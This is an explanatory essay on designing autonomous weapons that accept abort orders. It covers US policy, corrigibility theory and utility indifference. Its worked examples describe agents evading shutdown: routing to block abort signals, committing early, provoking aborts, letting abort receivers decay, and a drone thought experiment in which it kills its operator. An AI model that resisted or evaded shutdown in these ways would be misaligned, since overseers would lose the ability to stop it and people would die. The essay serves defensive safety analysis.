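# Making autonomous weapons accept abort orders: utility indifference, safe interruptibility and shutdown-neutral preferences

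## Why a weapon might work against an abort order

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition comes almost word for word from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still does after activation, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at one particular aircraft, engages only the targets an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end an engagement. The directive counts this kind as autonomous too, because it needs no one's input to continue.

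Kelley Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the Congressional Research Service, matches these classes to the phrases the press uses: a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. States have not agreed on an international definition, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says the term has "no settled meaning" even within Washington. The American wording may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June to update the directive. No new text had come to light by early December.

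An abort order is an authorised order to an activated weapon to stop, divert, return or disarm. A commander might send one because a ceasefire has begun or a bus has pulled up beside the target, and the law of war sometimes requires the attacker to call off the attack. A weapon is recallable if it can carry out such an order and has no disposition to avoid one. Engineers usually worry about whether the weapon can carry out the order, and for most existing weapons a disposition to avoid it is science fiction.

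### Which machines can have the problem

Militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, lists as examples loitering munitions, anti-radiation missiles and the Phalanx gun, which many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. A gun like the Phalanx runs a fixed program. It fires when a radar track meets certain conditions and stops when the crew switches it off. The program does not compare a future in which the gun keeps firing with one in which it is off, so it cannot rank being switched off as worse.

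Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same concession about software generally in *Corrigibility*, which set out much of the theory in this area. It is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. They argue that trouble starts when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a successor that has no button.

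The two kinds of machine differ in whether they have a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. Weapons developers are moving toward machines that do, because they want weapons that keep working without a radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls that link the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. The paper proposes a system that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It says nobody has yet fielded a system that does all of this, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. Narrower functions such as automatic target recognition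 are routine in Ukraine.

So the worry mostly concerns weapons that are still in development. But the main reason for buying this kind of autonomy is to let the weapon operate without its radio link, and the abort order usually travels over that same link.

### The patrol aircraft

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. The number is a score that designers write down or that training produces, and it doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. An action's expected utility is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The policy of an agent that maximises expected utility is to always take the action with the highest average.

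Suppose an armed patrol aircraft has a utility function that assigns 10 to a completed mission and 0 to an aborted one, regardless of the fuel and time used before the abort. On the open route, where the radio works well, the chance of an abort is 0.4. A shadowed route keeps high ground between the aircraft and the transmitter. The extra fuel and time this route takes reduce the utility of a completed mission by 1, but the chance of an abort is only 0.1 because the high ground blocks most orders.

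| Route | Chance of an abort | Value if completed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Shadowed | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The aircraft picks the shadowed route, although its calculation includes neither the operator nor a preference for disobeying. It obeys every abort order it receives on either route, but it receives fewer on the shadowed one. Out of 100 missions, the commander wants to stop 40. All 40 stop on the open route, but only 10 stop on the shadowed route, and the other 30 go on to an attack that the commander has tried to cancel.

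The result does not depend on finely chosen numbers. With a penalty of 1, the aircraft prefers the shadowed route if that route brings the chance of an abort below one third. If the route brings the chance down to 0.1, the aircraft will accept a penalty of up to about 3.3, a third of the mission's value. The frequency of aborts matters more. Suppose the high ground always blocks three orders in four. The aircraft then prefers the shadowed route only when the chance of an abort on the open route is above roughly 13 per cent. If commanders recall it on one mission in ten, it takes the open route (9 against about 8.8), and if they recall it on one in five, it takes the shadowed route (8 against 8.55). A weapon could therefore behave perfectly in a quiet theatre and start to avoid orders in one where commanders call off many attacks, with no change to its software.

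Soares and colleagues prove the general version. In their model an agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility is its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a separate shutdown score if somebody does. Now suppose some action lowers the ordinary score a little and also lowers the chance of a press. Their first theorem states that there is always a threshold such that, if the shutdown score lies below it, the agent prefers that action. The threshold is

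v − (p × c) / d

where v is the ordinary score after the evasive action, c is what the action costs, p is the chance of running on without it, and d is how much the action raises that chance. For the aircraft, v is 9, c is 1, p is 0.6 and d is 0.3, so the threshold is 9 − 0.6/0.3 = 7. The designers valued an abort at 0, far below 7. Had they valued it at exactly 7, both routes would have come out at 8.8.

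Some actions that fit this pattern are benign, as Soares and colleagues point out. An aircraft that burns extra fuel to take a second look at its target lowers the chance of an abort, because a commander with a clear picture has less reason to call off the attack. Most commanders would welcome the second look. The theorem identifies an incentive, but people still have to judge whether a given way of acting on it is acceptable.

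### When the weapon learns its route

The aircraft so far plans its route using a model of the world that includes the chances of an abort. A system can learn the same behaviour without such a model. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy towards whatever scored well. A simulated aircraft might fly many thousands of missions, receiving 10 for each one it completes, less 1 if it takes the longer, shadowed route, and 0 whenever the simulated operator aborts. Flights on the open route will average 6 and flights on the shadowed route 8.1, so training will push the system towards the shadowed route if it tries both often enough.

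Nobody has to write an abort probability into this system, and it need not represent the radio. It may have learned only that flying through valleys scores well. This makes the fault harder to find than in a planner, where an engineer can search the model for the place where aborts enter the calculation. A learned policy shows only a habit of flying low, which could have several harmless explanations.

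The planner and the learner both lose value when stopped, have some options that change the chance of being stopped, and have a model or training history that links those options to the lost value. Without that link, the incentive disappears, so a planner whose model left out aborts would compare 10 with 9 and fly the open route. These conditions require less than the general intelligence that Soares and colleagues had in mind. A system needs some understanding of its shutdown code to disable it, but it needs only a route planner to prefer a valley. More capable systems can also interfere with their shutdown directly, and researchers have recorded language models doing this in tests.

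A weapon may fail to receive an abort order because of jamming, terrain or a broken receiver. The remedy for these communications failures is better links and rules for what the weapon does when it loses contact. But if the weapon has an incentive to avoid receiving the order, better links won't remove that incentive.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known illustration of the second kind of weapon is a thought experiment that Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* quotes the society's summary of his talk at length. In that summary, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human gave the final go or no-go.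 Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, and it lost the points it would have earned whenever the operator said no. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone began to destroy the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

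The story spread worldwide on 1 June. By the next day the Air Force had denied it, and Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quoted a spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, calling it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air Force would not need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". The War Zone's reporter reasonably wondered how much a headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at one base, but Hamilton's own correction makes a hidden test unlikely. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found no evidence for the original account and could not trace who had devised the thought experiment.

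No machine did this, so the story provides no evidence about real weapons, including how often such behaviour arises or how much training it takes. It still offers an argument about incentives, with the same structure as the patrol aircraft example. The drone scores points for destroying the site and none for accepting a refusal, so it has an incentive to take any action that prevents the refusal.

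The argument also depends on details that Hamilton left out. Killing the operator helps the drone only if silence counts as permission. If the drone needed approval before every shot, it could earn no more points once the operator was dead, so it would have a strong reason to protect both the operator and the tower. The drone must also have been able to fire at the operator without approval, so the human go or no-go cannot have been a physical lock on the weapon. The War Zone asked why the designers took away points for attacking friendly forces when they could have ruled out such attacks altogether, for instance with geofencing. A thought experiment can leave these details open, but a weapon's designers have to settle them, and settling them well removes a good part of the danger before any theory of corrigibility is applied.

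Wood is less alarmed by the story. He notes that an operator could veto the drone's attacks, so it was a poor example for campaigners against weapons that operate without human control. He reads the case as an alignment problem, in which the drone did what its designers literally asked for and not what they wanted. He argues that a drone that behaved like this in testing would fail its review, and that finding such faults is the purpose of testing. He also sees the drone's ingenuity as useful. Two writers at the US Army War College have proposed putting a robot into a situation for which it is badly equipped and letting it explore new ways to fight, and Wood thinks a drone that finds its way round an obstacle is showing that kind of ability. He is right that militaries will want it. But a drone can be good at getting round obstacles without distinguishing the enemy's from its commander's,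 and a test catches only the evasions that the test scenario makes possible.

### From penalties to corrigibility

Hamilton's imaginary trainers added a penalty, as most people would do first. The patrol aircraft shows the problem with this. Suppose its designers subtract 3 for choosing the shadowed route, whatever happens afterwards. That route's expected utility falls from 8.1 to 5.1, so the open route, at 6, now has the higher value. But suppose there is also a coastal route where interference blocks most of the signal. Taking it lowers the mission's value by 2, to 8, and cuts the chance of an abort to 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and no penalty applies to it, so the aircraft chooses it over the open route.

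Soares and colleagues object to penalties on these grounds. A penalty leaves the incentive unchanged, so the system searches for something the penalty's definition does not cover. Even if the search finds nothing, they think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs it. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The objection is weaker for a simple machine. If an aircraft can choose among only six routes, an engineer can check all six, and a penalty or an outright ban may be enough. The objection grows stronger as the options become too many to check, and a weapon that plans its own way to a goal has a great many options.

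Soares and colleagues call the property that would make penalties unnecessary corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts by those responsible for it to alter it or switch it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least to report the damage, and it preserves their ability to correct it, even when it creates new subsystems. A corrigible aircraft would accept the abort, send honest reports to the operator, report a dead receiver, and pass the order on to any smaller drones it has released. Soares and colleagues stress that they study the shutdown button as a small model of correction in general and do not expect anyone to install such buttons on real agents. For weapons the model is nearly literal, since an abort order is a shutdown button operated by radio.

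Researchers have proposed three formal ways to remove a weapon's reason to resist an abort order. Utility indifference adds a compensating amount to the value of being stopped, so that the weapon expects the same utility whether or not the order comes. Safe interruptibility changes how a learning system treats interruptions during training, so that they do not alter the behaviour it learns. The third, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), gives the weapon preferences between runs of equal length but none between runs of different lengths, so that it has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

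## Stating what the weapon must do when ordered to abort

A buyer who wants a recallable weapon might require it to obey every abort order it receives. The patrol aircraft on its shadowed route receives only 10 of the commander's 40 abort orders but obeys all 10, so it would score 100 per cent. If the requirement counted the orders the commander sends, the same aircraft would score 25 per cent.

Counting the orders sent is the better rule, but it makes the score depend on the enemy's jamming as well as on the weapon. The requirement must therefore specify the terrain, distance and strength of jamming under which the buyer will count. It must also specify what the weapon has to do when ordered to abort, who may give the order, how fast it must take effect, how late it can still work, and what happens to anything the weapon has already launched. Existing rules settle only part of this.

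### What American rules and bills require

The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Its interface must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. It must also have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which, "governable", requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

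None of these provisions quite creates a duty to accept an abort order. The clause on ending engagements enforces limits that people set before launch, and the governable principle covers weapons that misbehave. When a commander calls off an attack because a ceasefire has begun, the weapon may be doing what its designers intended, inside its time window and area, so neither provision clearly applies. The deactivation clause comes closest, but it sets no deadline, and a procedure that works only before launch might satisfy it.

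The directive's strongest wording is in its definition of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. But the directive doesn't require autonomous weapons to be operator-supervised. It encourages supervision by exempting some supervised weapons from a senior review, namely those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. An unsupervised weapon can pass that review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

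The update that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 was due by 3 September. Just Security described it as pending in late July, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum indicates that the new version must respect a requirement that AI systems be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action includes both an abort order and a software patch issued a month later.

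The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. An abort mechanism can disable a weapon, so under this policy it matters who controls it. A weapon that could be shut down from the manufacturer's server would appear to break the policy, as would one that accepted an abort order from anyone with a suitable radio.

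Congress may add to these rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would require that human operators can supervise these weapons, that the weapons include methods for intervention or termination, and that fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, specify testing criteria, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee paired these conditions with a call to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text was still a committee draft when the association reported on it in the July/August issue of its journal. The two chambers have to agree on a final bill and may drop or rewrite these sections.

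Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), goes further. It went to the same committee on 8 June, but the committee based its draft mainly on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The HALO Act would require clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", along with status reports in real time or near real time. A weapon could not widen its own permitted targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation. If it could not complete an engagement within its limits, it would have to stop until an operator and a commander had evaluated the case. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could not select new targets on its own.

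International law requires attackers to call off some attacks but has no detailed rules for building weapons that can be called off. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A non-binding declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, recommends safeguards such as the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Its wording is close to that of the governable principle and has the same gap.

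States had a chance to start work on binding rules in November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to resist. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. People writing a weapon's specification therefore can't copy the abort requirement from a treaty.

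### What the order demands and who may give it

A gun can obey an abort order by ceasing to fire, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a single-use munition may have no way to land. For such weapons the order has to name an end state, such as diverting to a given area, returning to base or disarming. It also has to rank these end states, because the preferred one may be out of reach. The order might require the patrol aircraft to return to base, or to fly to a disposal area at sea if it lacks the fuel to return. If it can reach neither, it might have to disarm and come down on one of several patches of empty ground marked in advance. Designers could instead let the aircraft choose the spot where it would do the least harm, but the buyer would then also have to check its judgement of harm, which is harder than checking a marked map.

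The Senate draft would require manual control, which differs from an abort because somebody has to fly the aircraft, usually over a link that carries far more data than a short coded order needs. An operator supervising twenty drones can send all of them one abort order but can't fly all twenty by hand.

The White House memorandum's definition of the chain of command is an obvious starting point for deciding who has authority. It covers the designated succession of people who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective, which still leaves many people. The HALO Act gives ultimate control over the use of force to a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon. Read literally, this could mean a general far from the weapon. But the bill assigns the procedures for terminating and disabling the weapon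 to trained operators, so more people could stop it than could be held responsible for its use.

This makes sense for an attacking weapon, because a mistaken abort usually loses a mission, while a missed one may kill everyone on the bus. But if a gun is protecting a ship from missiles, a mistaken abort at the wrong moment could sink the ship. Each extra person with abort authority is also someone an enemy can impersonate. The specification should therefore list who holds the authority for each weapon and each phase of its mission. It also needs a rule for conflicting orders, the simplest being that a stop order prevails until someone repeats the whole activation procedure.

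### How fast the order must work, and until when

Every weapon has a last abort point, the moment after which no order can change what it does. The commander has to give the order before then, because it takes time to arrive and take effect.

Suppose the patrol aircraft carries a bomb that glides for 60 seconds after release and has no receiver, so its last abort point is the moment of release. If an order takes 8 seconds to reach the aircraft through a relay, and the aircraft needs 2 seconds to check it and act, the commander must send the order at least 10 seconds before release, or 70 seconds before impact. If the bomb instead had a receiver and could steer to empty ground until 5 seconds before impact, the commander could send the order as late as 15 seconds before impact, assuming the same delays. That would give people 55 more seconds to notice the bus and order an abort.

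The commander's information is also delayed. If the picture on the screen is 20 seconds old, the commander can respond only to events that happened at least 30 seconds before release, even if they decide instantly. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status" but sets no limit on how old that feedback can be, and the HALO Act's "real time or near-real time" is only slightly stricter. A usable requirement has to limit the total time from an event at the target to a change in what the weapon does.

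The requirement should also set a limit for slow cases, because an average delay can hide them. The average could be 4 seconds even if one order in fifty took two minutes. It would be better to require that 99 orders in 100 take effect within 10 seconds under the stated conditions.

The weapon may also be able to move its own last abort point. An aircraft that releases its bomb from farther away commits itself earlier, and if most abort orders come in the last two minutes before the planned release, releasing two minutes early avoids most of them. The aircraft can do this without interfering with the radio, and the early release could look like a sensible precaution against enemy air defences. The mission plan should therefore state the earliest time the weapon may commit itself, and the weapon should need approval to commit earlier. The weapon should also tell the operator when that time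 is approaching.

### What the weapon launches or directs

A weapon may release something it can't recall. The simplest case is a bomb without a receiver, and a harder one is a carrier aircraft that releases six small drones. If each drone receives a relayed abort order 95 times in 100, and failures are independent, all six stop only about 74 times in 100 (0.95⁶). For all six to stop 99 times in 100, each drone would have to receive the order about 99.8 times in 100. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent while the commander faces a one-in-four chance that at least one drone carries on. Jamming tends to hit all the drones together, so aborts would fail less often than this calculation suggests, but in a bad case all six drones may carry on.

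Some weapons direct others without launching them. An uncrewed aircraft might find a target and send the target's position to an artillery battery. If the aircraft then aborts and flies home, the battery still has the position. The abort order has to make the aircraft withdraw the target data as well, or go to the battery separately.

The directive fits this case badly because it excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A drone that only finds targets may fall outside it, even if its reports automatically trigger a strike. CSIS proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The HALO Act partly closes the gap. Its definition covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, rather than only those that can "select and engage" them, and its requirements extend to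 weapons that use AI only to recommend targets. A buyer can write the requirement broadly without waiting for either change.

### Five conditions on the weapon's goals

These choices describe what people should see when they send an abort order, but a weapon could satisfy them and still work to prevent the order. The best starting point for ruling this out is a list of five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The table translates each condition into a requirement for a weapon.

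| Condition on the utility function | Requirement for the weapon |
|---|---|
| It gives the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button. | After an authorised abort order, the weapon reaches the ordered end state by the deadline, however close it was to finishing its mission. |
| It gives no reason to prevent the press. | The weapon does not choose routes, release times, radio settings or reports that make an abort order less likely to be sent or to arrive, unless the mission plan allows it. |
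| It gives no reason to cause the press. | The weapon does not provoke an abort, and aborts by itself only in listed circumstances. |
| It gives reason to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. | Everything the weapon launches or directs accepts the abort order up to a last abort point that the plan allows. |
| Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal. | When no order comes, the weapon performs its mission as well as a similar weapon without an abort function. |

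The requirement against preventing an abort is the hardest to check, since a low route with poor reception may also be a good way to avoid radar. One sign is a change of plan when only the abort rate changes, as when the patrol aircraft switches to the shadowed route once aborts become common enough. So the requirement can be that, all else equal, a higher expected abort rate never moves the weapon towards a plan with worse reception. A move towards better reception is harmless. This test catches a planner that includes aborts in its calculation, but it can miss a system that learned in training to fly through valleys and now does so at every abort rate. To catch that, the buyer needs to compare systems trained with different numbers of aborts.

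Designers who set the value of an abort too high could create a weapon that tries to get itself stopped. Suppose they raise that value from 0 to 12, above the 10 for a completed mission. The open route then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8. The aircraft could instead circle over a crowded market, where the commander calls off the attack 80 times in 100. If this lowers the value of a completed mission to 9, the expected utility is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.4, so the aircraft heads for the market. Soares and colleagues prove that there is always some shutdown value above which an agent prefers an action of this kind. They warn that an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else presses it.

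The ban on self-caused aborts needs exceptions, because the directive requires a weapon to end an engagement, or ask an operator, when it can't stay within its limits. A reviewer can check each self-abort in the mission log against a list of permitted reasons, such as leaving the approved area.

The last condition protects the buyer from a weapon that is safe because it is useless. The directive similarly explains that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". But the condition conflicts with the one on other agents, because checking the links to six drones takes time and fuel that could have gone to the mission. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but leave the question open. They reject "at all costs", because an agent with that instruction might use its resources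 to check repeatedly that it can still be shut down. A weapon's specification can settle the question crudely with a budget. For example, it might let the aircraft use up to 5 per cent of its fuel to keep or restore its abort link, and forbid it to release a drone that has failed its link check.

In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions in the table, even in a model with two decisions. A buyer who requires all five in a contract is therefore asking for something researchers had not achieved at that time. It is still better to list all five and record which ones the weapon fails.

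### When "shut down" means flying home

The mathematics in *Corrigibility* assumes that someone has already specified what shutting down involves, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. A program on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power. In their example, an agent that has begun to put up a building may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, and parts of it must keep running for hours or days if it has to take down what it has built.

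An armed aircraft in flight has the same difficulty, because cutting its power would drop it, with its bombs, on whatever lies below. Taken literally, the HALO Act's phrase "disable all weapon system functions" would include the functions that keep the aircraft flying, which can't be what the drafters want. So after an abort order the aircraft has to fly home, perhaps for an hour, and during that time it is still armed and still pursuing a goal, though a different one.

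The new goal can also cause problems. An aircraft rewarded for reaching base may drop its bombs to save fuel, or fire at a radar that threatens its route. It may also have a reason to avoid a second order that tells it to ditch at sea. An aircraft ordered to come home without live bombs can comply by bombing the target first. Soares and colleagues expect this sort of problem from any shutdown policy that requires an agent to dispose of dangerous materials. They call it perverse instantiation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine fulfilling the words of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose.

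Most of these cases become easier if the specification splits the abort into two stages. The weapon first loses its permission to use force, within seconds and with no exceptions for fuel or self-defence. Engineers can check this stage separately, because it doesn't depend on how well the aircraft navigates. The second stage is recovery, which may take an hour and needs limits on where the aircraft may fly and what it may drop. A commander may reasonably decide to let the aircraft defend itself on the way home, but then a person should approve each shot, because otherwise it would still be operating as an autonomous weapon after the abort.

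With these choices made, a buyer can define a successful abort. An authorised person sends the order early enough for it to take effect before the last abort point, under the conditions in the specification. The abort succeeds if all of the following then happen:

- From the deadline onwards, neither the weapon nor anything it has launched or directs uses force, apart from items that had already passed their own approved last abort points.
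- The weapon reaches the ordered end state, or the highest-ranked alternative still within reach, in the time allowed and without leaving its recovery limits.
- It continues to accept further orders until it gets there, and it reports truthfully where it is and which items it could not stop.

An abort order that never arrives counts as a failure whatever the cause, and investigators can determine afterwards whether the radio or the weapon's choice of route was at fault. Orders that arrive too late must be counted separately. If they are left out, a weapon that commits itself early will appear to have an excellent success rate, because aborts it would have failed become late orders instead.

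## Utility indifference: compensating the weapon for being stopped

The obvious fix for the patrol aircraft is to raise the value of an aborted mission above 0. Utility indifference is the careful version of this fix, and adds an amount called the compensation term.

### Why a fixed payment fails

Suppose the designers credit the aircraft with a fixed amount c whenever a commander aborts the mission. The open route is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c, and the aircraft still takes the shadowed route if c is below 7. If the credit is too high, the aircraft provokes aborts instead. For example, a manoeuvre that alarms the operator might raise the chance of an abort from 0.4 to 0.9 and lower the value of a completed mission from 10 to 9. The manoeuvre is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which exceeds the value of the open route when c is above 10.2.

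Any compensation between 7 and 10.2 avoids both problems, but the range is this wide only because evasion and provocation each reduce the weapon's utility by a full point. If each reduced it by 0.1, the compensation would have to lie between 9.7 and 10.02. Soares and colleagues note that the less utility the weapon loses through manipulation, the closer the compensation must come to the value of the mission.

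That value also changes in flight. Suppose the designers chose c = 8, which works for a mission worth 10. On the way, the aircraft learns that a second missile launcher has joined the first, and a completed mission is now worth 16. The open route gives 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.8 and the shadowed route 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 8 = 14.3, so the aircraft takes the shadowed route. If the mission's value had fallen to 5, the open route would give 6.2 and the alarming manoeuvre 7.6, and the aircraft would try to get itself stopped. No single value of c works for missions worth both 10 and 16, because the first needs c to be at most 10.2 and the second needs it to be at least 13.

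*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) found the same problem in a simulated car factory. At each step, an agent builds ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. The public will press a button against petrol cars after the sixth step, unless the agent gives up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car scores 2 before the press and −2 after it. Holtman tried seven scores for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the score was 1.5 or below and for an earlier one when it was 2.5 or above, and did not lobby when it was exactly 2.

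People could choose the compensation at the moment of the abort, but Holtman points out that the agent would then have a reason to lobby them about it. The planner could instead calculate the compensation from the mission's value at that moment.

### The compensation term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned on people. An AI that foresees this will seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that it values being blown up as much as getting away with its plan. Seizing the detonator then gains the AI nothing and adds a step that could go wrong. The designers can do this without understanding the AI's goals, because they only shift its utility by a difference that the AI can calculate.

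Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for their model with two decisions. In the version for a weapon, a₁ is whatever the weapon does before it learns whether an order has come, such as choosing a route. U_N is its normal mission score and U_S is a score for carrying out an abort well. The combined utility is:

- U_N, if no abort order comes
- U_S + f(a₁), if an abort order comes

The compensation term f(a₁) is the difference between two averages:

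f(a₁) = E[U_N | no order; a₁] − E[U_S | order; a₁]

The first average is the mission score the weapon expects after a₁ if no abort order comes, and adding it removes the weapon's reason to prevent an order. The second is the abort score it expects after a₁ if an order does come, and subtracting it removes the reason to cause one.

Suppose an orderly flight home scores 4 from the open route but only 2 from the shadowed one, because from there the aircraft has to find its way out of the high ground.

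| Route | Mission score if no order comes | Abort score | Compensation | Total if an order comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Shadowed | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Each route now has the same value whether or not an abort order comes, so the chance of an order no longer affects the choice. The aircraft compares 10 with 9 and takes the open route. If the mission's value rises to 16 in flight, the compensation rises with it, and the comparison becomes 16 against 15.

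The general proof takes a few lines. Let q be the chance of an order after a₁. The expected utility of a₁ is

(1 − q) × E[U_N | no order; a₁] + q × (E[U_S | order; a₁] + f(a₁))

Put the definition of f(a₁) into the second bracket. The two averages of U_S cancel, and the bracket becomes E[U_N | no order; a₁]. Both terms now contain the same quantity, with weights that add up to 1, so the whole expression equals

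E[U_N | no order; a₁]

The chance q has dropped out, so before an order comes, the weapon chooses exactly as it would if its only goal were its mission and it assigned zero probability to an order ever arriving.

The weapon still obeys an abort order when one arrives. By then a₁ is in the past, so f(a₁) is fixed and cannot affect the choice among the remaining actions. The weapon picks the one that scores best on U_S, which is to abort properly. In a real mission, the order could come at many different moments, and Soares and colleagues say the compensation then needs a separate value for every partial history of the flight.

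Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour effective disbelief. A gambler who thought a coin could never land heads would bet on tails at any odds. A gambler who knew the coin was fair but received the same fixed sum whenever it landed heads would do the same, because the bet would only affect the payout on tails. Like the second gambler, the compensated aircraft can predict aborts accurately, but its predictions do not affect its plans.

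The same method handles an order to divert, which gives the weapon a new mission. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adds the expected value of the old goal at the moment of the switch and subtracts that of the new one. The agent pursues the old goal fully until the switch and the new one afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change.

Compensation removes the planner's bias against routes with good reception, but gives it no extra reason to choose them. If the shadowed route were slightly better for the mission, say 10.1 against 10 because it avoids a radar, the compensated aircraft would take it. The commander would again lose 30 of 40 aborts, for a gain of 0.1. The method also needs an explicit utility function that engineers can adjust, and many military systems have none.

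### The weapon lets its abort equipment decay

An aircraft that plans as if no abort order will come gains nothing from keeping its abort receiver powered. Suppose powering the receiver lowers mission value from 10 to 9.9, because the power could run another sensor. The aircraft then switches the receiver off.

Designers might hope to prevent this by putting a severe penalty in U_S. Suppose the aircraft can release a small drone with or without a working abort link, and checking the link takes time worth 0.1. U_S is 0 if everything stops on command and −1,000 if the drone attacks after the abort order.

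| Choice | Mission score if no order comes | Abort score | Compensation | Total if an order comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the link | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Skip the check | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the whole penalty for actions that are worse for the abort. By Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues, the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better for the mission, no matter how much worse it is for the abort. They link the result to a conflict between two of their conditions, pursuing the normal goal and keeping other agents stoppable.

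*Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which means that anything that makes a shutdown go worse also raises the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the agent has no reason to keep the compensation term, because deleting it doesn't lower the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, so that deleting the term would lower expected reward slightly.

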